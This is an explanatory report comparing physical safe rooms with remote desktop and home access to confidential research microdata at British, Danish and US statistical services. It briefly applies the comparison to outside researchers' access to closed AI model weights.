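# Physical safe rooms and remote desktop access for confidential research data and AI model weights

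## What safe rooms and remote desktops control

Statistical offices and health services hold microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than published totals. Researchers often need the records themselves. An office can release some microdata with names removed and details blurred, but this rarely works for business and health records because the blurring tends to destroy what the researcher wanted to study, as Ritchie (2008) explained in *Secure access to confidential microdata*. Such records usually stay in a secure data service, an organisation that lets approved researchers analyse confidential data inside an environment it controls. In Britain this is usually called a trusted research environment (TRE).

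Many of these services began with a safe room, a supervised or access-controlled room where researchers must go to use the data. Many now offer a remote desktop, a session that runs on the service's servers and sends only a picture of the screen to the researcher's own computer. Access from the researcher's institution counts as remote working, and access from a private address counts as home working. In a remote job system, researchers submit code and receive checked results without opening the data. This can be slow, according to sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a guide for statistical offices, because staff check every script and every result, and a small coding error can mean waiting a full turnaround for the next result. Companies that hold closed AI models face a similar choice when outsiders ask to examine those models.

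### A day in a safe room

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run a network of safe rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Under the procedures in its *Researcher Handbook* (2020), the Bureau gives a researcher with an approved project Special Sworn Status before she starts. She then faces the same penalties as Bureau staff for disclosing confidential information: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Her duty of confidentiality lasts for life. A British service would call her an accredited researcher, meaning someone a service has vetted, trained and bound to its rules by agreement or law.

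A researcher enters with a Bureau badge and must badge in even when following a colleague through the door. Except in an emergency, she may not let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and researchers who have forgotten their badges. If everyone follows these rules, the Bureau knows who is in the room and when.

Inside, the researcher works at a thin client, a simple terminal that displays work done on a distant server. The servers are in the Bureau's computer centre, and the rooms hold no census or tax files. She logs in with a personal account, works in her project's own space and can choose from a short list of statistical programs. Laptops, tablets and USB drives are forbidden. The network doesn't connect to the internet or e-mail, and system logs link terminal activity to her account. If she wants to use a dataset of her own, Bureau staff have to load it for her.

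Researchers may bring their phones into the room. They may not browse, text, email or stream on them, and they must step outside to take a call, but the Bureau relies on researchers to follow these rules and, presumably, not to use the camera. Most researchers can also use the room at night and on holidays, with little or no staff support.

Controls are much tighter on what leaves. Data services use "egress" for any movement of files or data out of the secure environment, and "output checking" for the review of results for disclosive content before release. The economist's handwritten notes count as confidential and stay in the room. She may not put an unreviewed result into an e-mail from memory, even one to the Census Bureau, or discuss it with a sworn co-author outside a secure facility. To get a table out, she submits it with a memo and supporting counts, and a disclosure officer checks,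 among other things, that each estimate rests on enough people or firms. The Bureau tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for this review. If she needs only the sign and statistical significance of her estimates, a faster review takes about a week.

### The same work on a remote desktop

Suppose the economist now does the same analysis from her university office. There is no badge, so the service has to identify her through the login. *Challenges for Traditional Approaches to Confidentiality Protection* (Thygesen, 2003) described how Statistics Denmark rented each researcher a token that secured the connection and admitted only the authorised person. A service can also refuse connections from unfamiliar network addresses. British services generally do this for remote working, but *Home and remote access* (Ritchie, 2024) pointed out that the address may not show whether someone is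 working from home. If the researcher connects through a host machine at her university, the service receives that machine's address, which doesn't show where she is.

After login, working through a remote desktop differs little from working in a safe room. The researcher sees what she would see in the room, including the records themselves, while the data stay on the server. She cannot save the data to her own disk, and the service can turn off the shared clipboard and shared drives that people usually use to move material between two computers. The account, project space, logs and isolated network are all part of the server's setup, so they work as they do for the safe room. Output checking does not depend on her location either, but it varies between countries. The early Danish system e-mailed results to researchers every five minutes and staff checked the logged messages afterwards, whereas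 the Census Bureau reviews results before releasing them.

With remote access, the service no longer controls the room or the terminal. It cannot see who is standing behind the researcher, or whether she is pointing a phone at the screen. Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, called this second weakness the "photographic hole". They also conceded that no remote desktop can fully stop a program on the user's own machine from capturing the screen. A terminal that belongs to the service is a better defence, since the researcher cannot install such a program on it. British services partly address this by requiring remote users to connect from a computer that their employer supplies and maintains.

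The American safe room is itself a kind of remote desktop. The Bureau describes the link from the room's terminals to its servers as remote access, and permits it only from inside the facility. An economist in the room uses the data remotely, just as she would from her office.

The Five Safes are data services' standard vocabulary for comparing such arrangements. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) began with four in 2003 and had added the fifth by 2008. Green and Ritchie (2023) put them as questions in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. Is this an appropriate use of the data (safe projects)? How far can the service trust the users (safe people)? How much protection does the physical and technical environment give (safe settings)? Is the level of detail right for the purpose (safe data)? Could the results breach confidentiality (safe outputs)? Each answer is a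 matter of degree, and a service can accept less control in one area if the others make up for it.

On this view, only the setting changes when the economist moves from the room to her office. Her project, her vetting, the detail in her records and the checks on her tables can all stay the same. The server side of the setting doesn't change either, so the only differences are the space around her screen and the computer she works on.

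### Remote access before 2020

Statistics Denmark began letting researchers work at terminals on its premises in 1986. Its paper *Access to micro data* records that from 1993 to 2000 they could also send in programs and get the output back. In 2001 it began to let approved institutions connect from their own workplaces. In December 2002 its board decided to treat the room and the remote connection as equivalent for data security, which gave remote users access to every dataset available in the room. Thygesen, writing for the office a few months later, reported an "explosion" in remote use and expected the room to close.

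In the terms of the Five Safes, Denmark compensated for having less control over the setting by taking more control over people. The board revised the access rules so that only an institution of some permanence, with a chief researcher and several analysts, could qualify, because sanctions would have little force against anyone else. The office could make unannounced visits. A researcher who broke the agreement faced exclusion for at least three years, and the institution would lose its own authorisation for a period.

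By August 2005 the office had authorised 132 institutions with more than 300 active researchers, compared with 71 researchers who had used the on-site arrangement in 1997. That June it had also allowed access from private addresses under certain conditions, according to Borchsenius (2005), in *New Developments in the Danish System for Access to Micro Data*. Both Danish papers state that no severe violation of the rules had occurred. This is the office's own account, and it appears in the passage on checking e-mailed output, so it is better evidence about output than about who was looking at the screens. The scheme has since grown to more than 500 institutions and 4,000 active users, according to the abstract of *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025), from the ISI World Statistics Congress.

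Sweden and the Netherlands built similar systems. The United States dealt with the burden of travel by opening more safe rooms. The first opened in 1994 in the Census Bureau's regional office in Boston. Gray (2020) counted six more locations opened from 1998 to 2004, eight from 2005 to 2014 and fifteen from 2015 to 2020.

Britain used both safe rooms and remote desktops. The ONS opened its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in January 2004 with ten academic users, who worked on thin clients. Ritchie likened it to a laboratory where guards search visitors on the way in and out. Because the locks on the "virtual door" were strong, the office could give researchers more freedom inside. Researchers still had to travel to an ONS site, but in 2008 the office was testing access from a few other government buildings, hoping to bring 95 per cent of British researchers within an hour of a terminal. Two academic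 services, the UK Data Service for social scientists and SAIL, a Welsh service for linked records, offered remote access from the start. The ONS had also begun to offer it before the pandemic.

When the ONS closed its safe room in 2020, the remote desktop access that replaced it had been in routine use in Europe for nearly twenty years. The change for British services was that researchers could now connect from home, rather than only from their own institutions.

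### Why statistical offices kept their rooms

Many offices kept their safe rooms partly for legal reasons, even though the two arrangements seem to differ so little. American law forbids the Census Bureau to release anything that reveals a respondent's identity or information, and the Bureau treats even revealing that a firm appears in the data as a disclosure. Tax records are also subject to the Internal Revenue Service's own safeguards and penalties. In Britain, much depends on the data owner, the department or body that decides who may use a dataset and from where. All the non-health services that Ritchie reviewed accepted that data owners could veto a place of access, so a service may have to keep a room for one owner's data even if it provides all its other data by remote desktop.

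A duty of confidentiality does not by itself determine where researchers must view the data. Danish law allowed authorities to pass personal data to scientists fairly freely, but Statistics Denmark itself decided that microdata should never leave its office. Because the data stayed there, the agency could take the view that showing them to a researcher on a remote screen was not formally a disclosure.

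Its reason for being stricter than the law was public trust. Borchsenius wrote that the risk of irreparable damage to the production of statistics outweighed the convenience of individual researchers, and Thygesen feared "a major publicity disaster" among citizens who perhaps did not know how their records were being used. The Census Bureau goes further and wants to avoid even the perception of disclosure. It reasons that people who expect a leak will stop answering surveys whether or not one happens. A clean security record only partly addresses this worry. A locked room is also easier to explain to the public than an encrypted session, which probably had some influence.

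Safe rooms have one plain technical advantage over remote desktops, which is protection against onlookers and cameras. A remote desktop service can only make rules about them. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata*, which now permit home working, list the people who must not see the screen, including the researcher's family. A room can keep such people out, but its other protections depend on the room. Arenas and colleagues distinguished three kinds of research space. Open spaces include libraries and cafés. Medium-security spaces admit only known people and guard against prying eyes. Only high-security spaces require researchers to leave their phones outside and work on machines locked to the desks. Arenas and colleagues reserved these for cases where organised criminals or foreign states might go after the data and an infiltrator on the research team is a serious possibility.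 The American rooms, where phones are allowed and staff are often absent, fall short of that standard. Their control over cameras rests on the researcher's oath, much as it would at home.

### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by training it. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own, without any monitoring or restrictions the developer applies. Companies with closed models therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let the public use the models only through an app or a programming interface.

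Outside researchers can study such a model with three levels of access. With black-box access, the researcher sends in a question and sees only the model's reply, somewhat like using a remote job system. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, so the researcher can trace how the model arrives at an answer or retrain it to see whether its safeguards hold.

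When outsiders ask for the deeper kinds of access to a closed model, its developer is in roughly the same position as the statistical offices in the 1980s, because they want to work on something it will not hand over. The developer can invite them to a supervised facility, or it can keep the weights where they are and open a remote session. That session might run inside a confidential computing enclave, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted in use and can prove to outsiders which code it runs. The question is whether researchers who need access to the model's internals must travel to such a facility or can do the work remotely.

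## Britain's statistical services close their safe rooms in 2020

Before the pandemic, researchers generally had to visit a safe room to use the confidential records in the ONS's Secure Research Service. They could connect from their own offices only if their employer had a suitable agreement with the ONS, as four organisations did in March 2020. The current form of that agreement is called Assured Organisational Connectivity. The ONS did not normally let anyone connect from home because of concerns about data security.

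### Home access at the ONS

When lockdown began, the ONS closed its safe rooms and drew up a temporary policy with its suppliers and security experts. At first it limited home access to people whose employers had a connectivity agreement and whose research mattered to the current work of government or public services. Applicants had to explain what the consequences of a delay would be. ONS staff and the data owners decided each case, and the ONS promised an answer within two working days.

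Successful applicants signed an extended set of security procedures. They had to be in the UK and use a computer provided by their employer. They also had to connect through the employer's virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between a user's machine and the employer's systems. If anyone connected without approval, the ONS could cut off that person's whole organisation. The ONS acknowledged that the policy would delay some research.

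The main legal basis for this work is the Digital Economy Act 2017, which allows but does not require public authorities to disclose personal information for research in the public interest. An accredited service removes the identifying details and lets accredited researchers use the records in "a secure environment", as the UK government called it when consulting on the Act's research code. Some ONS projects rely instead on the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007.

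The Research Accreditation Panel, which oversees the use of both Acts, did not interpret this as requiring a supervised room. Its members welcomed the home-working arrangements in April 2020, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020). The May minutes show that they agreed home working set a precedent for more flexible access after the pandemic.

Use of the remote service grew quickly. In a 2021 ONS conference abstract, *Remote access to secure data in the ONS Secure Research Service*, O’Donnell counted 81 organisations with connectivity agreements and around 200 projects using the service remotely, many of them from home. The ONS later announced that it had passed 100 organisations. But the arrangement was still formally temporary. According to the minutes of the UK Statistics Authority's December 2021 meeting, the ONS had extended it for only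 six months. At the same meeting, two epidemiologists who had advised the government on COVID-19 complained about how long they had waited for remote access, which spared their team the travel but required connectivity paperwork.

The ONS kept some of its safe rooms, and by June 2022 those in Newport and Titchfield were back at full capacity. The London room closed later that year because the ONS was moving to a shared government building. In *Introducing the Integrated Data Service*, the ONS cited security and operational constraints on moving the room there. Ritchie later reported that the closure had sharply reduced London researchers' options.

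Data owners now assign each dataset one of three access levels, under the rules in the ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service*. At Level 1, researchers must use a safe room or a SafePod, a small supervised room at a university. Level 2 adds the offices of organisations with a connectivity agreement, and Level 3 adds researchers' homes. The strictest dataset determines the level for the whole project, even if every other dataset in it is open to home use. Home users may connect only from a registered address and may use their phones only to receive a login code.

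Remote access gives researchers with Level 3 data and a suitable employer much more freedom than the ONS rooms, which open from nine to four on weekdays and have to be booked. The University of Dundee's *Secure access to data* tells the university's staff that they can connect at any hour from their office or home. The ONS had planned to replace the Secure Research Service with a newer platform but decided in 2025 to keep the service running indefinitely, according to *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) from ADR UK, a publicly funded partnership that opens government records to researchers. By July 2026 the ONS counted 868 current projects across all routes of access, 254 of which had started in the previous twelve months.

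### Scotland, the UK Data Service and Wales

Scotland's electronic Data Research and Innovation Service (eDRIS), part of Public Health Scotland, also closed its safe room and switched projects to remote access one at a time. Each team had to ask the privacy panel that had approved its project to amend the approval. Some amendments came very quickly, and others took a little longer.

In ADR UK's *Access to secure data during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), two of the researchers described the change. Ben Matthews had been running statistical models that took four hours or more, and the safe room was across Edinburgh from his office, so he could rarely combine this work with a day of meetings. David Henderson needed a university computer rather than the safe room, so he travelled from the Highlands every fortnight. If a result needed a small correction after he had left, he had to wait two weeks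 to make it. Both said they worked faster from home. Henderson also thought his home was more secure in one respect, because he could make sure nobody else saw his screen, which he could never quite do at the university.

The UK Data Service already let researchers connect to its Secure Lab from their institutions, but the pandemic closed their offices, and the support team thought the lab might have to close too. Scott's *Success in strange times* describes how data owners then agreed to temporarily let users access some of the data from home, with consent given case by case. The service also moved its compulsory training online, shortened it from six hours to three and a half, and held the first session on 2 April 2020. Staff checked each trainee's face on the webcam against a scan of their identity document.

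SAIL, the Welsh service, had offered remote access from the beginning and simply added home working. Most of its projects under the Digital Economy Act also use Welsh health records, which the Act doesn't cover, so they need two approvals.

According to Ritchie, every service that had introduced home working still allowed it in August 2024. The Scottish arrangement was still officially temporary, and the Scottish Government, which owned some of the data, had said it intended to return to safe rooms. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel renewed eDRIS's accreditation in December 2025.

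### Two services that kept their rooms

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, still makes researchers come to its Datalab, a room in its Stratford office in east London that opened in 2011. They can use it only at set hours on set days. In its *Research Future Strategy*, HMRC (2025) reported that researchers saw the single location as a major barrier to using tax data.

HMRC considered closing the Datalab and moving everything to the ONS, but decided to put more of its core datasets into the ONS service and keep the Datalab for specialised tax research. That research often needs complicated supplementary data, and HMRC wanted its own specialists available to explain them. It also considered opening more rooms around the country, but rejected this because of the cost, the delay and the limited benefit compared with remote access. Instead it planned to assess by March 2026 whether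 a secure remote connection to the Datalab was feasible and, if so, to build one afterwards. In July 2026 HMRC was still telling applicants that the Datalab was a physical facility and that it could not help with travel costs.

This endorsement of safe rooms is weaker than it first appears, because HMRC's argument for the Datalab is mainly about expert support, which doesn't obviously require the researcher to be in Stratford. Researchers can already use some HMRC data through the ONS from their employers' premises. The Datalab operates under the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005, which HMRC says governs who may use its data and why. The Act probably doesn't rule out remote viewing, since there would otherwise have been little point in studying that option.

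The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency (NISRA) is the other exception. Ritchie's 2024 paper listed only NISRA and HMRC as still requiring a visit. Like the ONS, NISRA uses the Digital Economy Act as its main legal basis, although it relies on older powers for health data. The panel renewed the accreditation of both services at the same meeting in June 2024, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2024). The Act therefore seems to let each service and its data owners choose between a room and a remote desktop.

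### Ritchie's review

Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, studied home working during a two-year review for the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds British social science and much of its data infrastructure. He drew on 2022 interviews with secure facilities and on conversations with users and data professionals throughout the review. He concluded that remote and home working had greatly increased research productivity, "with no evidence for an increase in risk".

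The services told him that researchers travelled less, chose their own hours, asked for fewer outputs and could look at the same screen as their colleagues. Home working made the data usable for some disabled researchers and for people with little time. No service expressed a negative view. The services accepted that they had less control over where people worked, but agreed that researchers generally followed instructions, and they knew of no reported risk to confidentiality.

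Ritchie also found that the ONS deliberately accepted less control over the setting in exchange for stronger commitments from researchers' employers. An organisation must meet the ONS's physical, technical and governance standards before its staff can connect, and the ONS reviews its certification every year. At St George's, University of London, a medical school, *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) made the deputy principal for research responsible for the contract and required a register of everyone allowed to use the data. Like Statistics Denmark's scheme twenty years earlier, the ONS's arrangement gives colleagues and managers something to lose if one researcher misbehaves. It does not let the ONS see into the researcher's home, so it raises the penalty for careless viewing more than the chance of catching it.

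He proposed that home working within the UK should become the default for accredited services. Data owners who wanted researchers to use an office or a safe room would have to provide evidence that this was needed. In return, services would require researchers to use their employer's computer and VPN, and employers would need a sensible policy on confidential work in public places. Services would also have to state clearly whether researchers could work from a hotel or another university, or share their screens.

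### Testing the finding on risk

The evidence on productivity is fairly convincing because Matthews and Henderson could say exactly which delays had disappeared, though nobody in the review measured productivity. The claim about fewer outputs is less certain, because Scott wrote that requests at the Secure Lab fell at the start of the pandemic and then rose, especially from late 2020. Both accounts could be true if each project requested fewer outputs while more work got done, but Ritchie gave no counts to test this.

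His finding on risk depends on what share of breaches the services would have noticed. Suppose that 200 projects use the data from home, that each has the same independent chance of a breach, and that the service hears of none. If it would notice every breach, the upper limit on the breach rate is about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it would notice only one in ten, a figure chosen for illustration, the limit rises to almost 15 per cent.

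The service can probably detect some kinds of breach quite well. Wherever the researcher is sitting, files still have to pass the service's checks before they leave, and its logs record what each account did. But if a researcher photographs the screen or a partner reads it, the service would find out only if someone confessed or the information turned up elsewhere. The clean record is therefore weakest as evidence about this risk of working from home. Ritchie himself wrote that there was no evidence on how well people kept to the rules about where they could work.

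Henderson's case is stronger when home working is compared with earlier arrangements. Researchers using SAIL and the UK Data Service had worked for years in university offices, which the services could not see either, and Henderson's experience suggests that a home may sometimes be more private than an office. ONS users who had previously gone to a safe room, however, did lose supervision when they began working from home.

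A formal risk review could have examined these cases separately. When Ritchie wrote, none of the services that had changed their policy during the pandemic seemed to have stated explicitly how they had rebalanced their risks and controls. The ONS had explained its position informally several times, but not in a risk review. In 2021, while home access was running, an external accreditation team rated the ONS service's compliance with the selected security and capability controls as "Good" or "Mature", and the panel renewed the service's accreditation that year and again in 2024. These ratings are useful evidence about the service but little evidence about researchers' homes. When lockdown kept the team from visiting new applicants in 2020, it assessed them by video and offered only partial accreditation until someone could inspect their physical security in person.

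Ritchie's informants also had an interest in the answer. They ran the services, their users liked home working, and a reported breach would have reflected badly on them. Their testimony still deserves some weight, because they were well placed to know about incidents and a service would take a considerable risk by concealing a serious one. But Ritchie did not formally interview researchers, who are the only people likely to know about most lapses at home. He relied instead on views they had expressed in other circumstances. UWE Bristol's *ESRC Future Data Services* describes his policy papers as "normative think pieces", meant to suggest ways forward. His finding is best read as an informed judgement that no known incident should prevent home working, not as an estimate of how often confidentiality fails there.

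### The data owners' case

Ritchie reported that data owners did not recognise the benefits of home working and were keen to restrict it. They have a better case than this suggests, because a department that supplies records has to answer for a leak, while most of the gain from easier access goes to researchers and their universities. Its minister has little reason to accept even a small extra risk to save researchers the cost of travel. In April 2020 the accreditation panel was still waiting for the Department for Work and Pensions to approve three projects it had first seen the previous November. The department was working through the security controls so that the arrangement would satisfy its Secretary of State.

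Sanctions offer such a department limited comfort, because a neighbour who has read confidential data will still know it after the service bans the researcher. A supervisor in a room can prevent some breaches as they happen. In its breaches policy, the ADRN (2015), an earlier British network for research on government records, acknowledged that remote access limited the direct supervision of researchers and that it was relying on their trustworthiness.

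Data owners also have a strong bargaining position because the Digital Economy Act permits them to share data but does not require it. A department that loses its veto over where its data is accessed may decide not to share at all, so closing every safe room could end access to some datasets. This is probably the best reason to keep a few rooms open, even if home working is as safe as Ritchie believes.

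Data owners who allow access from offices but not from homes have a weaker case. An office has locks and perhaps colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, but it has more passers-by. The people who most value a safe room's protection seldom bear the inconvenience of using one. HMRC's users told it that having to travel to Stratford limited their research.

### Screen sharing

Two researchers on the same project often want to look at a table together. If both are accredited and have permission to use the data, one can share her screen on a video call without obviously exposing anything new. The danger is that someone without permission may also be on the call or sitting beside her colleague.

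In 2022 every service that offered a remote desktop allowed screen sharing between accredited researchers, but none had a formal policy on it. Only the ONS's planned new platform mentioned it in draft user agreements. Some staff worried that data owners would object if they saw it written down. They also expected researchers to share screens even if the rules forbade it, and they could not stop them. Ritchie found that this "don't ask, don't tell" approach was still dominant in 2024 and that it confused users and some staff.

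He argued that screen sharing could improve security. If colleagues can discuss a half-finished table inside the secure environment, they don't need to request its release. They can also prepare a conference presentation there and ask for one final set of results. Staff then have fewer files to check, and a disclosive figure is less likely to get out.

He answered the worry about unauthorised viewers by saying that researchers know how valuable screen sharing is and how easily they could lose it, so they take care to protect it. This is plausible for people who expect to use confidential data throughout their careers. It gives less assurance about a researcher who is leaving the field, or about a moment of inattention. The threat of losing access also depends on someone finding out about the unauthorised viewer, which is difficult with screen sharing.

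Ritchie's argument from trust relied on the services' view that researchers follow instructions, yet he reported that researchers would probably ignore a ban on screen sharing. He made a similar prediction about rules that tie home working to one address, because researchers would find them excessively cautious. Both can be true if researchers mostly obey rules that seem reasonable to them, but a data owner may want a rule precisely because researchers do not share its sense of the risk. The ONS has since adopted such a rule, requiring home users to work from a registered address, and says it monitors compliance continuously. Monitoring may reveal some unusual connections, but a link through a university's host machine can still hide where the researcher is.

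This makes the burden of proof in Ritchie's proposal more important than it looks. Neither data owners nor services can easily show whether home working has caused breaches, so the side that has to produce the evidence will often lose. Ritchie wanted the default to favour access partly because, in his experience, data owners soon get used to whatever becomes normal. He also argued that existing policy was already supposed to work this way. At the ONS, data owners still set the access level of each dataset. Smart Data Research UK (2025) reported that the ESRC's next step is to help its services connect with one another and offer more consistent access. A common default would fit that plan.

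A data owner could meet Ritchie's test without waiting for a breach, for instance by showing that one glance at the screen would identify a large company from its turnover and location, even with the name removed. That would be a good reason to keep that dataset in a safe room, but a much weaker reason to keep a survey there if a single row reveals almost nothing about anyone.

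## The US Census Bureau lets researchers work at home

In December 2020, the US Census Bureau still let researchers use its confidential records only in its network of safe rooms, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Its February 2026 handbook allows some researchers on some projects "virtual access", which in practice means working from home. They must follow detailed conditions, and anyone who discloses what they see can face prison.

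### From headquarters to the home

The Bureau had no public version of its business microdata, so before 1994 economists who wanted to use the data had to visit its headquarters and work with its staff, as Gray recounted. Robert McGuckin, then head of the Bureau's Center for Economic Studies, wanted to reach more economists by setting up "remote locations", which at the time meant secure rooms in other cities.

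The network then grew mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks (list from UT Dallas, 2020), but coverage remained uneven. According to America's DataHub (2023), a consortium that works with federal statistical agencies, most users were professors and graduate students at major research universities with a centre on campus or nearby.

The Bureau was already piloting virtual access when the pandemic restricted entry to the centres. In 2020 it widened the pilot to researchers who had existing projects and met certain criteria, according to *Virtual Access during COVID*, a notice from the University of Wisconsin's centre (WiscRDC). These researchers took extra training and faced random audits, and the agency responsible for each dataset had to agree. America's DataHub still described virtual access as a pilot in 2023.

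Virtual access speeds up projects less than one might expect, because it removes the cost of travel but none of the steps between starting a project and releasing its results, as Mary Campbell explained in America's DataHub's *Project Update Webinar* (2024). But a researcher who could reach the room only once a month might finish sooner if she can work at home every week. Campbell's colleague Mike Castro said researchers report that home access greatly helps their productivity, but the programme still needed to measure this. He expected the benefit to vary, since some teams rely on working together in person.

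### The conditions for working at home

Researchers can't join the network from home. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, requires new researchers to begin their first project in a physical centre, where they also collect a badge and attend an orientation. They need to belong to one of the centres' partner institutions or make another arrangement, such as paying for a seat. Home access saves them later trips, but it doesn't remove the institutional barrier that kept many people out of the network.

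Every dataset on her project must also be eligible. If one is not, all work on the project must be done in the room, much as the strictest dataset sets the access level for a project at the ONS. A researcher with two projects may be able to work on only one of them at home, and the Bureau may approve her but refuse a colleague on the same project.

She then has to designate one workspace in her home and secure it to the Bureau's standard. Her university office does not qualify. The ONS has the opposite rule for Level 2 data, which researchers can use in an approved office but not at home.

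A researcher working at home may have only one device in her workspace, the personal computer on which she opens the Bureau's virtual desktop. Phones, tablets and other computers must stay outside, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. This rule is stricter than the one in the centres, where researchers may keep their phones, but it depends almost entirely on the researcher obeying it. The centres have security cameras, intrusion sensors and an administrator on site at least some of the time, so a researcher who photographed a screen there might be seen.

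Before a researcher can work at home, her local administrator trains her in the rules for virtual access and tests her on them. She signs a Remote Access Agreement confirming that her workspace meets the requirements and that she accepts the penalties for breaking the rules. The administrator then inspects the workspace by video at least once a year. If she moves during the project, the Bureau suspends her home access until it approves the new address.

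The inspection can establish that the room exists, that it has a door and that the desk does not face a window. It is much weaker evidence of how the researcher works. If she uses the data at home on 100 days a year, one inspection covers part of one of them, when she is presumably more careful than usual. Unannounced audits like those in the 2020 pilot would reveal more, although a researcher could still put away a phone before answering the call.

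### Which agencies allow it

Much of the data in the centres belongs to other agencies, and each decides for itself. On the list of April 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics allow home access to their projects. The Census Bureau allows it for most of its own data. Six bodies refuse:

- the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality
- the Bureau of Labor Statistics
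- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS)
- the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration
- the Federal Reserve Board's Microeconomic Surveys Unit

The Bureau's position on which data researchers can use at home has since become less clear. Title 13 of the US Code protects what the Bureau collects in its censuses and surveys, and Title 26 protects tax information from the Internal Revenue Service. The April 2025 rules made most Title 13 data eligible for home access, including data mixed with tax records. But the Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, revised in June 2026, limits home access on Bureau projects to projects that use only Title 13 data.

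This matters most to economists, because the Bureau uses tax records in many of its data programmes, chiefly to build the lists of businesses it samples from. If the narrower rule applies, much business research has to stay in the centres. The June 2026 guidance may be loosely worded, since it also states that all project work must take place inside a secure facility. The February 2026 handbook doesn't settle the point and refers researchers to their administrator. Further changes are possible, as the Bureau was inviting comments on its data security requirements until 8 September 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026).

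### The health statistics centre builds its own

The NCHS, which refuses home access through the Census Bureau's network, has built its own remote desktop, the Virtual Data Enclave. It saw the cost of travel as a barrier. In FedScoop's *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave*, Neil Russell, the director of the NCHS's Research Data Center, pointed out that a researcher in New Mexico, which had no centre, had to go to Texas, Colorado or Utah.

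By March 2024, researchers were approved to use the enclave at their employer, not at home, according to *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)* (Russell, 2024). They log in with two-factor authentication to a Windows desktop from which the NCHS has removed web browsers and the screenshot tool. The usual blocks on downloading and copying apply, as does output checking. The enclave was then hosting four projects from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the NCHS's parent agency, and one from the Food and Drug Administration. Researchers outside the government were to get access later. The enclave cost $370,000 to operate that financial year.

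Russell acknowledged that the enclave carries more disclosure risk than a room. The NCHS tries to reduce that risk by having the researcher's employer sign a data use agreement that, among other things, forbids photographs of the screen. In exchange for the agreement, it waives the background investigation. The Census Bureau instead investigates the researcher closely and then lets her work at home, where her employer has no control.

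In *Location of Access*, the National Center for Health Statistics still tells researchers that they can use restricted data only at a research data centre. This seems to be out of date, because CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2026) lists the extra agreement that enclave users must sign. In an application published in June on the federal SAP Portal (2026), the applicants also asked to use restricted records from the national health and nutrition survey through the enclave.

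Inspection is again the difficult part. Russell told FedScoop that the NCHS inspects remote workplaces virtually. In a separate programme, the NCHS lets outside organisations hold its data and has committed to inspecting non-federal sites at least once during each agreement. *NCHS Annual CIPSEA Implementation Report* (Miller, 2026) recorded that the agency inspected no off-site facilities in 2025. That figure may not cover the enclave's virtual checks, but it suggests that a commitment to inspect is hard to keep.

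### Special Sworn Status and British accreditation

Special Sworn Status exists because Title 13 lets only sworn officers and employees examine individual census and survey returns. The law also lets the Bureau use temporary staff who take the same oath, so the Bureau in effect makes researchers temporary staff. Their projects must benefit the Bureau's work, and even well-qualified researchers have no right to the status.

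Getting the status takes at least three or four months. Applicants submit fingerprints and a notarised document, give their history of residence, work and foreign travel, and are interviewed by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for federal posts. They must be affiliated with a US institution and have lived in the country for three of the past five years. They must also renew the status and repeat their training every year.

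The offence is narrower than the Bureau's warnings suggest. Section 214 of Title 13 applies to a sworn person who "publishes or communicates" protected information obtained through her work. The statute still lists a maximum fine of $5,000, but later law has raised it to the $250,000 that the Bureau quotes. Tax records have stricter rules. A researcher who deliberately looks at a neighbour's tax record without needing it for the project breaks the law even if she tells nobody. Users of NCHS data face the same maximum fine and prison term for wilful disclosure under a separate law on statistical confidentiality.

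British accreditation under the Digital Economy Act 2017 depends more on competence. An applicant needs a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or about three years' experience of quantitative research. She must also take a course in handling confidential data, pass a test and sign a declaration, but she doesn't face an equivalent of the American security interview. Accreditation lasts five years. The Act makes it a crime to disclose personal information knowingly or recklessly in breach of its research provisions, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

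The American system is therefore better at excluding people with a criminal record or a suspicious history, while the British system is better at excluding people who wouldn't recognise when a table reveals confidential information. Both rely on training to address the risks their screening misses. The British emphasis may be more useful for home working, since most researchers don't want to leak anything and mistakes are probably the more common danger.

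Statistics Canada ties accreditation to the place of work more directly than the Census Bureau does. According to the Canadian Research Data Centre Network's *Links to vRDC Dashboards*, it uses the sensitivity of the data and the researcher's accreditation to decide whether someone may work in a staffed room, an unstaffed room, or an approved private space such as a closed office or part of a home. Trust in the researcher therefore partly replaces supervision. The Census Bureau requires the same oath for work in a centre and at home, but those who work at home also need experience in a centre, training and an inspection.

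### Sanctions in practice

There seems to be no public record of a researcher being prosecuted for disclosing data from an American research data centre, or under the research provisions of the British Act. The Bureau's handbook mentions that cases may be referred to the Department of Justice but describes none. This could mean that serious breaches are very rare, that the services fail to detect them, or that the services prefer to deal with offenders quietly.

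The Bureau's written policy also sets penalties for a researcher who e-mails a colleague a result without asking for approval, even if the Bureau would have approved it. For a first offence, she loses access for a period that the programme's director decides, and the Bureau sends her a warning letter with a copy to her head of department or dean. After a second offence, she cannot apply for a new project for a year, and the letter normally goes to the head of her university. A third offence brings a lifetime ban.

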